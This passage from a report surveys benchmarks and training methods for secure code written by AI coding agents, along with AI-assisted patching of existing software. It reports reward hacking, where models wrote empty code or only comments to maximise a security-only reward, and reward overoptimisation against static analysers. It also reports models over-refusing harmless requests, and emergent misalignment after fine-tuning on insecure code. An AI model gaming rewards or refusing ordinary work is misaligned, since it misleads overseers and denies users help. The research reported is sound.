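The same caution applies to a widely publicised series of reports from Veracode, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged from 55% in the first report, and describes this as a ceiling that won't break. The test covers four types of weakness through 80 tasks, each of which asks a model to fill a gap in a single function without an agent's tools. Veracode's own static analyser judges the results, and the test does not check whether the code works.

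Veracode's average combines very different pass rates. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% of those on weak encryption, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting (letting an attacker's code into a web page) and 12% of those on forged log entries. Veracode explains that a model given only one function often cannot tell whether a value came from a user. A programmer might not be able to tell either. The flat average is evidence that models still don't protect such values by default. It does not mean that 44% of the code agents write is vulnerable, or that agents with access to a whole project have stopped improving.

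### Adding security requirements to the prompt

These benchmarks mostly use prompts that do not mention security or include only a general reminder about it. Farinha objects that a low score can therefore mean either that the model could not write the safeguard or that the prompt did not make clear the user wanted one. A better prompt might be enough to fix the second problem.

LSCBench provides the strongest evidence that a prompt can make agents' code more secure. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6% and GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, while their functional pass rates barely changed. These three models could evidently write many of the safeguards they had left out the first time.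 DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one percentage point.

But more than half of the tasks still failed, and the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or forbidden requests. A general request for security doesn't specify which data is private, so the project's owner has to supply that information.

More specific advice has had mixed results. In SusVibes, where the standard prompt already included a general reminder, Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid. The share of tasks it solved both correctly and securely rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share it solved correctly, whether or not securely, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the first share reached 14.5% and the second fell to 50.0%. The agent listed about seven types of weakness per task, although the average task had about one, and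 still often missed the right one.

Farinha found in an October 2026 study that security advice can reduce attacks without producing more usable programs. He compared three prompts on the 28 BaxBench tasks. The first did not mention security. The second included general requirements that a tool had selected from his security manual. The third, written by BaxBench's developers, named the weaknesses that the tests would check.

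| Prompt | Programs that worked | Worked and were secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security advice | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Exact weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With the manual's requirements, a larger share of the working programs resisted every attack, but fewer programs worked, so the number that did both rose by only one. Six programs failed functional tests that their counterparts written without advice had passed. Two had ordinary coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters, but the test used one with five. Another rejected a request because it contained an unexpected field.

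Farinha blames the tests for using values that weren't in the task. That complaint is fair for the password, since many owners would prefer the stricter rule. It is weaker for the unexpected field, because a program that rejects requests its users actually send is not much use to them.

A second experiment, with 59 short Python tasks and Claude Opus 4.7, gave a similar result. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The functional-and-secure rate rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but that increase could be due to chance. Farinha was testing his own manual, with one attempt per task and a language model judging the results. His samples are too small to rule out a useful improvement in the functional-and-secure rate. LSCBench's much larger test did find an improvement in that rate, perhaps partly because its researchers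 had confirmed that a secure solution could pass every functional test.

Agents can also check that a safeguard has not stopped the code from working. Al Mamun and Uddin built a system that looks up likely weaknesses for each task and writes both functional and security tests before it writes the code. It accepts a repair only if the new version does better on one kind of test and no worse on the other. On CWEval, this raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both functional and secure from 81.2% to 92.1%. Another method, which gave the model examples of vulnerable and corrected code, lowered that rate to 69.6%, and the code also worked less often.

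The new tests helped mainly by getting code to work. Across five models, the repairs made 71 more solutions both working and secure, and 66 of those had not worked before. A sensible prompt would therefore ask for security, state any rules that only the owner knows, and tell the agent to test normal use as well as attacks. Many users won't write such a prompt, which is one reason to reward secure code during training.

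### Agents' contributions to real projects

Benchmarks contain many tasks that invite security mistakes, but ordinary work may contain few. Kraishan studied pull requests (proposed changes to a project) made to public software projects on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. He compared 33,596 from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) with 4,027 that people made to projects that had also received agents' work.

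Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 of the pull requests for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the code. The search included pull requests that projects had not accepted. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. The difference came mostly from passwords and other credentials, and from commands that run text as code.

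Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, roughly twice the human rate. Its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others, so a pattern had more chances to appear. Per line of code, all five agents were close to the human level. The security analysis included only 241 of Claude Code's pull requests, so 9.5% is about 23 of them.

Kraishan also counted how often projects undid a change within 90 days of accepting it. They undid 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's, and the rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Projects undo changes for many reasons, and these rates don't reflect vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

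This is encouraging evidence about careless habits, but it doesn't contradict LSCBench, because a pattern search can find a password in the code but not a missing check on who may read a file. Agents in LSCBench most often left out that kind of safeguard. The comparison between agents and people is also imperfect. People may give agents easier jobs, and about 70% of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the group that supplied the human ones. Some of the "human" code may have come from an AI assistant whose use nobody recorded. The agents are also more than a year out of date.

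Kraishan notes that two of the best-known earlier experiments comparing programmers with and without an AI assistant reached partly conflicting conclusions. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found little difference. Both studied assistants that suggest code for a person to accept or change, so their results provide little evidence about agents that write a whole feature while the user does something else.

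### The missing human baseline

No one has yet given developers the same tasks as the agents, with the same descriptions and hidden tests, so we can't tell how Fable 5's 25.1% on LSCBench compares with a typical programmer's score.

Scoring above zero on SusVibes or SecureVibeBench doesn't show that an agent writes more secure code than people do, because the benchmarks include only tasks for which a developer wrote a vulnerable version. The original developers would therefore score zero. If the researchers had instead collected tasks that an agent got wrong, that agent would score zero and people would look better. A fair test needs developers who had no part in the original mistakes.

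Chen and colleagues designed SecureVibeBench to compare agents with people more fairly by putting the agent in the developer's original position. A static analyser found new suspicious code in 4.9% of agents' solutions, or 2.6% when counting only problems that the developer's own version did not have. Roughly half of the agents' apparent new problems therefore also appeared in the developer's version. However, half of such warnings are false alarms, and the comparison is only partial because it leaves out the main vulnerability in each task, which the developer had introduced by definition.

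A proper study would be expensive because LSCBench's largest tasks involve thousands of lines of code, but researchers could start with the smallest tasks, which have a median length of 94 lines. They could also test developers who work with an agent, since many companies now write software that way.

Even a good human baseline wouldn't show how often ordinary programming work contains a trap. Suppose that 2 in every 100 jobs contain one like those in LSCBench, and that agents miss three quarters of them. Agents would then add a vulnerability in only 1.5 of every 100 jobs, although the benchmark shows a failure rate of 75%. If 20 in every 100 jobs contained a trap, agents would add a vulnerability in 15. Nobody has measured how common these traps are, or what share of agents' vulnerabilities reviewers catch before the software reaches its users. Counts of newly reported vulnerabilities can't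 show how many agents add, because they also include old flaws that AI tools are finding in existing software.

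## Training models to write secure code: methods and experiments

Some models write secure code more often when the prompt asks for it, as the LSCBench results showed. Researchers have tried to train models to write secure code without being asked. The main difficulty is measuring security well enough to reward it, because a model can often raise its score without making its code safer.

### Why ordinary training favours working code

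A language model learns to program by predicting the next fragment of existing code, including code with flaws. Developers then often improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, software runs each one against functional tests, and training makes the higher-scoring programs more likely.

Functional tests seldom include malicious input. Suppose the task is to write a program that looks up hotel rooms by type and price. A test might search for double rooms under $150 and compare the result with the correct list. One program pastes the user's text into the database command, and another passes the text separately. Both return the right rooms and receive the same reward, but the first is open to SQL injection.

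In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on functional tests alone can remove safeguards a model already uses. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 85 database tasks. Before this training, the model's code worked in 55 tasks and passed a security analysis in 75. Afterwards, it worked in 74 but passed the analysis in only 5. Pasting text into the command may be the easiest way to get a query running, but the researchers did not test that explanation. The drop was much smaller on a second set of tasks with more varied weaknesses, where the share of code that passed the analysis fell from 39.0% to 34.8%.

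### Learning from repaired code

The earlier methods taught models security by example. SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models for Code*, is an add-on that can steer a code-completion model towards secure code or, for testing, towards vulnerable code. They selected its training examples by hand.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeCoder, which automatically collects pairs of code samples from public projects, showing code before and after a security fix. SafeCoder mixes these pairs into instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on requests and good answers. Across 60 test scenarios, the resulting models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30% more than models tuned without SafeCoder.

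Security fixes suitable for training are scarce. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeCoder found only 465 examples in 145 million code changes. The paper's method, ProSec, gets more examples by having the model make mistakes and then correct them.

ProSec first uses a general-purpose model to rewrite ordinary requests so that the resulting code is more likely to have a particular weakness. For example, a request for a program that finds the first non-repeating character in text becomes a request for a web page that does this and also displays the text. If the page doesn't check the text before displaying it, an attacker can use the page to run code in another visitor's browser. The rewritten requests produced about 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones.

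When a static analyser finds a flaw, ProSec gives the model a description of it and prompts it for a repair. A repair that passes the analyser forms a preference pair with the original code, and training makes the repaired version more likely relative to the vulnerable one.

A model trained only on these pairs may add safeguards where they don't belong, such as cleaning text for a web page in a program that has no web page. ProSec therefore adds companion pairs, which teach the model to prefer plain code for ordinary requests. When Xu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the companion pairs, the share of vulnerable code fell to 5.9%, but the model solved 15.3% of general coding tasks, compared with about 43% before training. When they kept seven tenths, 25.6% of its code was vulnerable and it solved 45.1% of the tasks.

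In the main experiment, ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable code written by CodeLlama-7B, an open model, from 52.0% to 26.0%. Training the same model on SafeCoder's examples reduced it only to 40.3%. But Xu and colleagues measured security and function on different tasks, so these figures do not show how often the same program was both secure and working. They also used static analysis both to produce the training pairs and to judge the security of the final code.

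### Teaching the rules directly

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly teaches a model the rules behind repairs, in two stages, instead of leaving the model to infer them from examples.

In the first stage, the model receives a coding request with the relevant security rules and reasons about them before it answers. For example, when asked to load a YAML file, a common format for settings, it should reason that unchecked input is dangerous and choose Python's `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. Software checks the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the model (train it further) on those that pass. The fine-tuning prompts omit the detailed rules, so the model has to learn to recall them.

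The second stage is reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks. A static analyser grades some programs for security, and functional tests grade others for correctness. Because the model could get full marks for security by writing no code, Liu and colleagues changed the reward for the security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal that contains no code, and 0 for vulnerable code.

This reward still favors refusal on difficult tasks. If the model has a 70% chance of writing secure code, attempting the task earns 0.7 on average, while refusing earns 0.8. To counteract this, the training also includes harmless security questions that the model must answer to earn its reward.

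Liu and colleagues compared their method with SafeCoder and ProSec on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Secure code (CodeLMSec) | Works and is secure (CWEval, Python) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | General coding tasks solved (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 48% | 86.8% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20% | 23.2% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 56% | 87.2% | 82.3% |
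| PurpCode, first stage | 54.7% | 52% | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| PurpCode, both stages | 98.4% | 52% | 96.8% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder's security score of 97.9% is misleading because the model had started refusing most harmless requests. PurpCode reached a similar score without that problem. The Python part of CWEval has only 25 tasks, so PurpCode's improvement from 48% to 52% and ProSec's lead over PurpCode are each a difference of one task. PurpCode's training rewards security and function on different tasks, which may be why it helped so little with programs that must be both secure and functional.

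Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so SafeCoder might have achieved better results if its developers had run it. SafeCoder also dates from when models had less training after the initial stage. Applying it to a newer model may undo some of that later training, a risk Xu and colleagues had pointed out.

### One reward for function and security

Yao and colleagues' method, REAL, grades every program for both function and security. With the weight written as *w*, its reward is:

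```
reward = (1 − w) × function + w × security
```

The function score is the share of functional tests that the program passes. The security score is 1 if a static analyser finds no flaw and 0 if it finds any. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much security counts. A program that fails to run gets −1 instead.

REAL's analyser follows data through the program. In the hotel example, it would start from the user's text and report a flaw if that text could reach the database command without a safeguard.

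The table shows why the function score is necessary. For simplicity, it ignores the penalty for programs that do not run.

| Program | Function | Security | Reward for security alone (*w* = 1) | Reward with equal weights (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Secure but passes half the tests | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

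An empty program contains no flaws, so a reward for security alone gives it the maximum score. In Yao and colleagues' early experiments, models learned to write empty code or only comments. If the reward weights security and functionality equally, only a working, secure program earns the maximum. An empty program still scores the same as a working but vulnerable one, and would score higher if security had the greater weight.

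The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on SecCodePLT+, their set of more varied tasks, with each reward in turn:

| Reward | Works | Passes security analysis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Function alone | 78.1% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Security alone | 34.2% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both (REAL) | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

The combined reward more than doubled the result of either part alone, with little loss of functionality. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own secure solutions reached 46.3%. This fine-tuning did slightly better than REAL on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can only reward good programs that the model writes, and a weak model writes few.

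These are strong results, but the same analyser was used to supply the training reward and to grade the final programs. If the model learned to write insecure code that the analyser misses, the final grades would not show it.

### Learned detectors and token rewards

Writing functional tests for thousands of tasks takes a lot of work, and many static analysers need a complete program that compiles. SecCoderX, introduced in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems. It uses a language model trained on known vulnerable code to judge security, and the model is given the type of weakness to look for.

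Across four benchmarks, the detector caught about 81% of vulnerable programs, but about 41% of its alarms were false. It still balanced catching vulnerable programs against avoiding false alarms slightly better than the larger commercial models in the comparison.

Without functional tests, SecCoderX needs another way to discourage useless code. It compares each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same request before training. The reward is:

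```
reward      = format + security + length + interaction
interaction = security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The format score is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly. The security score is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the new program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original. It is −0.5 if the program is more than 30% but less than 50% shorter, and −2 if it is at least 50% shorter or more than 50% longer. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the new program's structure matches the original's.

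Suppose the model gives three answers to one request. The first is empty, the second repeats the original flaw, and the third repairs the flaw and has a similarity of 0.8:

| Answer | Format and security only | With length added | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3 |
| Vulnerable, same length | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Repaired, similar length | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 |

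With only the first two scores, the empty answer ties with the repair. Adding the length score is enough to put the empty answer below the vulnerable one. The interaction term then multiplies the empty answer's security points by its negative length score, which produces a further penalty and widens the gap between it and the repair from 3 points to 10.6. This matters because SecCoderX scores several answers to each request and makes those above the group's average more likely.

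The reward does not measure whether the code works, so a program with the right length and structure but the wrong logic can still score highly.

Wu, Du and colleagues measured an effective safety rate, which gives a secure program credit in proportion to how well it works. Averaged over two benchmarks, this rate rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by about 2 and 3.5 percentage points for two other models. On one of the benchmarks, the rate depends on another language model's judgment of whether the code worked.

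In the same tests, SafeCoder and ProSec each reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate to about 20%. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' favourable result for ProSec. The two teams used different models and measures, and each was promoting its own method, so neither comparison settles how well ProSec works.

The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the detector's score lowered the effective safety rate by 2.6 points, and removing the length score lowered it by 2.3. Removing the similarity score raised it by 0.5 points, but the code worked less well. They did not report an experiment that removed only the interaction term, so the evidence that it helps is mainly arithmetic.

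A single score for a whole program also gives the model little information about which lines made it secure. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SRCode. A stronger teacher model identifies the tokens in each program that implement a safeguard, and SRCode gives each of those tokens a small bonus. If the program contains a vulnerability, SRCode spreads a penalty evenly over all its tokens.

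For example, suppose a 100-token program receives a penalty of 5 for a flaw and a reward of 0.2 for each token in a five-token safeguard. The penalty is spread evenly across the program, so every token loses 0.05, but each safeguard token still has a net reward of 0.15. Training can then encourage the safeguard while discouraging the rest of the program.

SRCode first fine-tunes the model to find and repair vulnerabilities, then applies reinforcement learning with these token rewards. On CWEval's 52 C and C++ tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 20 programs that were both working and secure, up from 15 before training. Fine-tuning alone produced 17, and adding reinforcement learning without token rewards produced 16. The token rewards therefore seem useful, but they account for a difference of only four programs.

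The method also depends on the teacher's judgement, because the bonus goes to code that looks like a safeguard to the teacher, whether or not it stops an attack. In principle, a model could earn more reward by adding unnecessary checks.

### FALCON: judging what a program does

REAL, SecCoderX and SRCode all judge security by analysing source code, and training can exploit errors in that analysis. This can lead to reward overoptimisation, where the measured reward rises while progress towards the intended goal stalls or reverses. FALCON, described in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, October 2026), tries to reduce this problem by attacking the program and judging its security from the results.

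FALCON's first component is a language model that acts as the attacker. For each function that the coding model has written or changed, the attacker usually writes 5 to 10 probes, which are short scripts that call the function with hostile input. The attacker does not specify the correct result or decide whether the function is secure.

For example, if the function should return files only from one folder, the probe places a file containing a unique marker outside that folder and tries to retrieve it through the function. FALCON runs the probe in a sandbox and records the input, output, errors and other effects. If the function returns the marker, it has exposed a file it should have protected.

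A badly written probe can produce false evidence. It might open the planted file itself and print the marker, or replace the function with its own version. FALCON's second component checks for this before and after the probe runs. It rejects probes that tamper with the function or perform the forbidden action themselves, and it confirms from the record that the function produced the reported effect. In one set of experiments, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, most of them at the check after the run.

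The third component judges the records that remain, in up to three stages:

1. A fixed rule looks for crashes caused by memory errors.
2. A set of 21 detectors looks for signs of particular weaknesses, such as a planted marker in the output. Another simple rule clears records that show no suspicious behaviour.
3. A language model judges any record that the first two stages leave undecided. It sees the task and the record but not the source code.

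FALCON labels a program insecure after one confirmed violation. If at least one valid probe ran and none found a violation, FALCON labels the program secure, which means only that it passed those probes. If no valid probe ran, FALCON reports that there is no evidence.

Judging the record of a run is easier than judging code, because the judge only has to decide whether that run broke a rule. Le and colleagues tested this on CWEval inputs whose correct verdicts they knew. GPT-5.2 was right 61.2% of the time when it read the source code and 88.0% when it read the record. The first two stages of FALCON, which use no language model, reached 97.5%, and adding GPT-5.2 as the third stage raised this to 98.6%. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, scored 56.7%.

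These accuracy figures apply only when the right attack is already known. In use, FALCON also has to find the attack, and its success depends a good deal on the attacker's skill. Allowed 10 to 20 probes per task, GPT-5.4 exposed a violation in 40.3% of CWEval tasks, while a small open model exposed one in 16.8%.

### Repairing code without retraining the model

Le and colleagues first used FALCON to repair programs at run time. The coding model writes a program, receives a description of any successful attack and tries again, for up to five rounds. Its parameters do not change, so it learns nothing that carries over to the next task.

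One experiment compared FALCON with three other sources of feedback on CWEval's 119 tasks, using GPT-5.4 mini as the coding model. The other sources were CodeQL, a language model that read the code, and an attacker that wrote complete tests with expected results. None of them had access to CWEval's own tests, which provided the independent measure.

| Feedback | Change in programs it judged secure | Change in programs that worked and were secure on the hidden tests |
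|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker's own tests | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 61.3% (73 programs) to 86.6% (103). The verdicts of the language model that read the code showed a 16-point improvement, but the hidden tests showed no overall gain. The model's feedback produced six more successful programs in Python, but four fewer in C++ and two fewer in Go.

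The accuracy tests suggest a reason, since even the stronger GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about half of the secure programs when it read source code. Feedback this inaccurate can lead a coding model to change safe code while leaving real flaws in place. An attacker that writes its own expected results can cause similar damage if those results are wrong.

FALCON's advantage was much smaller in full coding agents. Le and colleagues added it to three harnesses and tested four models on SusVibes, whose tasks involve changing existing projects. Averaged over the harnesses, each model's security pass rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and its functional pass rate also rose slightly.

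Part of the explanation may be that FALCON's detectors cover 33 catalogued types of weakness, while SusVibes includes 77. Attacks on individual functions may also miss flaws that depend on how several parts of a project work together. FALCON is a useful addition to a coding agent, but about three quarters of GPT-5.4's solutions still failed SusVibes' security standard.

### FALCON as a training reward

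In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues used FALCON's verdicts to train two open Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. This training changed the models' parameters, and the trained models write code without FALCON.

They used REAL's combined reward with equal weights for function and security, but took the security score from FALCON. During training, FALCON used its fixed rules and detectors but not the language-model judge. A program lost its security points only if a probe produced a confirmed violation. Programs with uncertain results kept their points, because repeated false alarms could teach the model to add needless safeguards that stop code from working.

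The researchers trained the models on 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks and tested them on 164 others, using functional and security tests that were not used to compute the reward. They compared FALCON with REAL's static analyser and with SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code.

| Source of security reward | 3-billion-parameter model: works and is secure | 7-billion-parameter model: works and is secure |
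|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. But when the smaller model trained with REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone, its results on the independent tests eventually worsened while its reward kept rising, which is the pattern reward overoptimisation produces.

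REAL reported that 60.4% of the programs a 3-billion-parameter model wrote for this dataset worked and were secure, but it judged security with the same analyser it had used in training. Le and colleagues used a different test and reported 38.8% for that method. They also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still a good reason not to grade a model with the tool used to train it.

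Combining FALCON with either REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM helped, but combining REAL's analyser with SecCodePRM did not. Analysers and learned detectors can recognise flaws that no probe triggers, and FALCON's observed attacks may keep the model from relying too much on those tools' mistakes. The best combination differed between the two model sizes, so it is unclear from these results whether REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM works better with FALCON.

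To save time, Le and colleagues wrote the probes once, using programs from the untrained model, and reused them for all 50 passes over the 655 training tasks. A model could learn to write code that withstands those particular probes but is no more secure in general. The gains on other tasks suggest that the model learned more than that, but those tasks came from the same dataset and involve similar weaknesses.

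None of these experiments trained an open model with more than 32 billion parameters or a leading commercial model. In the tests, the trained models mostly wrote short programs. FALCON's repair results were much weaker on whole projects, and the training results could be too. A convincing next experiment would train a stronger model with FALCON and test it, without further repair, on projects like those in LSCBench.

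### What happens when training rewards insecure code

Security training can also affect how a model behaves outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that contained vulnerable code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

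Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code as a comparison, to check whether any coding data would cause the harmful behaviour. The secure code did not cause it. This result does not show that training on secure code makes a model better behaved in general, because a model can avoid the harmful behaviour without improving on the original, which had already been trained to behave well.

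In another comparison, the training data presented the insecure code as educational, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that the code itself was not the whole cause. The model may have learned from the apparent purpose of the answers, picking up, for example, a willingness to harm a user who had asked for ordinary help. Secure code does not necessarily teach the opposite, because a programmer can write it for many reasons, including to protect a harmful service from its rivals.

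The result is more useful as a warning about training data. Most of the methods above use vulnerable code in some form, but they teach the model to avoid, detect or repair it. If mislabelled examples trained the model to write vulnerable code instead, its behaviour outside programming might also get worse. Developers who fine-tune a model for security should therefore test its general behaviour as well as its code.

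## Using AI to repair and rewrite existing software

Better training may reduce the flaws in new code that agents write, but agents also depend on kernels, sandboxes and libraries that people wrote years ago. AI can help repair this software one flaw at a time, translate it into a language that rules out some kinds of flaw, or prove that it meets a specification.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

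In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest security models so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and tracks the results on its disclosure dashboard (2026). The published findings include flaws in runc and Firecracker, two of the programs that confine agents.

A model first reports a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and, if it is real, rates its severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewers also check for an existing fix before they write to the maintainers, the people who look after the project. The maintainers then have to understand the flaw and write, test and release a patch. Distributors add the patch to their own versions of the software, and users install the update. By convention,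 the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw.

By 2 November, few findings had got as far as a patch:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
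| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Part of the delay comes before findings reach the maintainers. Outside firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the reports, although they had confirmed more than three times that many findings. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it and the firms have confirmed many real flaws they lack the capacity to report. The other 3,225 reports went out without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

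Maintainers are also overloaded. A model can search a thousand projects at once, but each patch needs someone who knows the project, and in open source that person is often a volunteer. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to the dashboard figures quoted in a message in the Openwall (2026) mailing-list archive. Over the next five months, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but Anthropic sent about six and a half new reports for every new patch, so the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

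A patch protects users only once it reaches their computers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the Linux kernel that an Anthropic researcher reported. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main distributors of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable.

### The dispute over Glasswing's results

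The security company VulnCheck judges the same records much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the itemised list behind the dashboard. That is only 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers but not fixed.

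Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the dashboard's 629 patched flaws include the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger's count is so much lower, but it may lag behind because the ledger withholds most details until the disclosure period ends. Anthropic defines the dashboard's figure as the number of reported flaws for which a patch has since appeared, so it seems the better estimate of patches written, though it is still only one in eight of the reported flaws.

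VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

VulnCheck's complaint about quality is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the figure includes flaws that maintainers may not think worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, published his verdicts on 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. One project can't establish a general error rate, but every wrong report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on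 a patch. Curl receives so many reports of low or medium severity that it now accepts them only in public.

Organisations that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies being able to change their own software without waiting for a volunteer. Cornelißen's service checks each finding and prepares a reproducible demonstration before contacting anyone. It has reported only 120 flaws, but maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

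Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. TNW (2026) reports that the credits will fund patches to widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that others can copy, and designs that eliminate whole classes of attack. They can pay for more scans and draft patches but don't directly provide more reviewers.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A model can also write the patch. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, so they knew which flaws the systems should find.

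A typical system combined fuzzing with language models. One model suggested inputs that might reach unexplored parts of the code. When an input crashed the program, another model used the crash to locate the bug and drafted a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input, and ran the project's tests to check that everything else still worked.

According to DARPA, the finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

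The finalists patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, while maintainers have patched 12% of those Anthropic reported. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DARPA's flaws were artificial and an automatic scorer judged the patches, not a maintainer who would be responsible for them for years. Still, the contest suggests that writing a plausible patch is no longer the slowest step. Review is slower and harder to automate, because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, it might reject the file that caused the crash but leave the faulty calculation in place, where a slightly different file could trigger it. Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch, which is prudent but leaves human review as the bottleneck.

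### What a memory-safe language prevents

Rewriting software in another programming language can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. In C and C++, a program can keep using memory after releasing it, or write past the end of the space it reserved. An attacker may be able to use such mistakes to alter other data or take over the program. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to these mistakes.

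Rust prevents most of them by tracking how long each piece of data exists. In this example, a program keeps a reference to a name after the list that contains it has gone:

```
let first;
{
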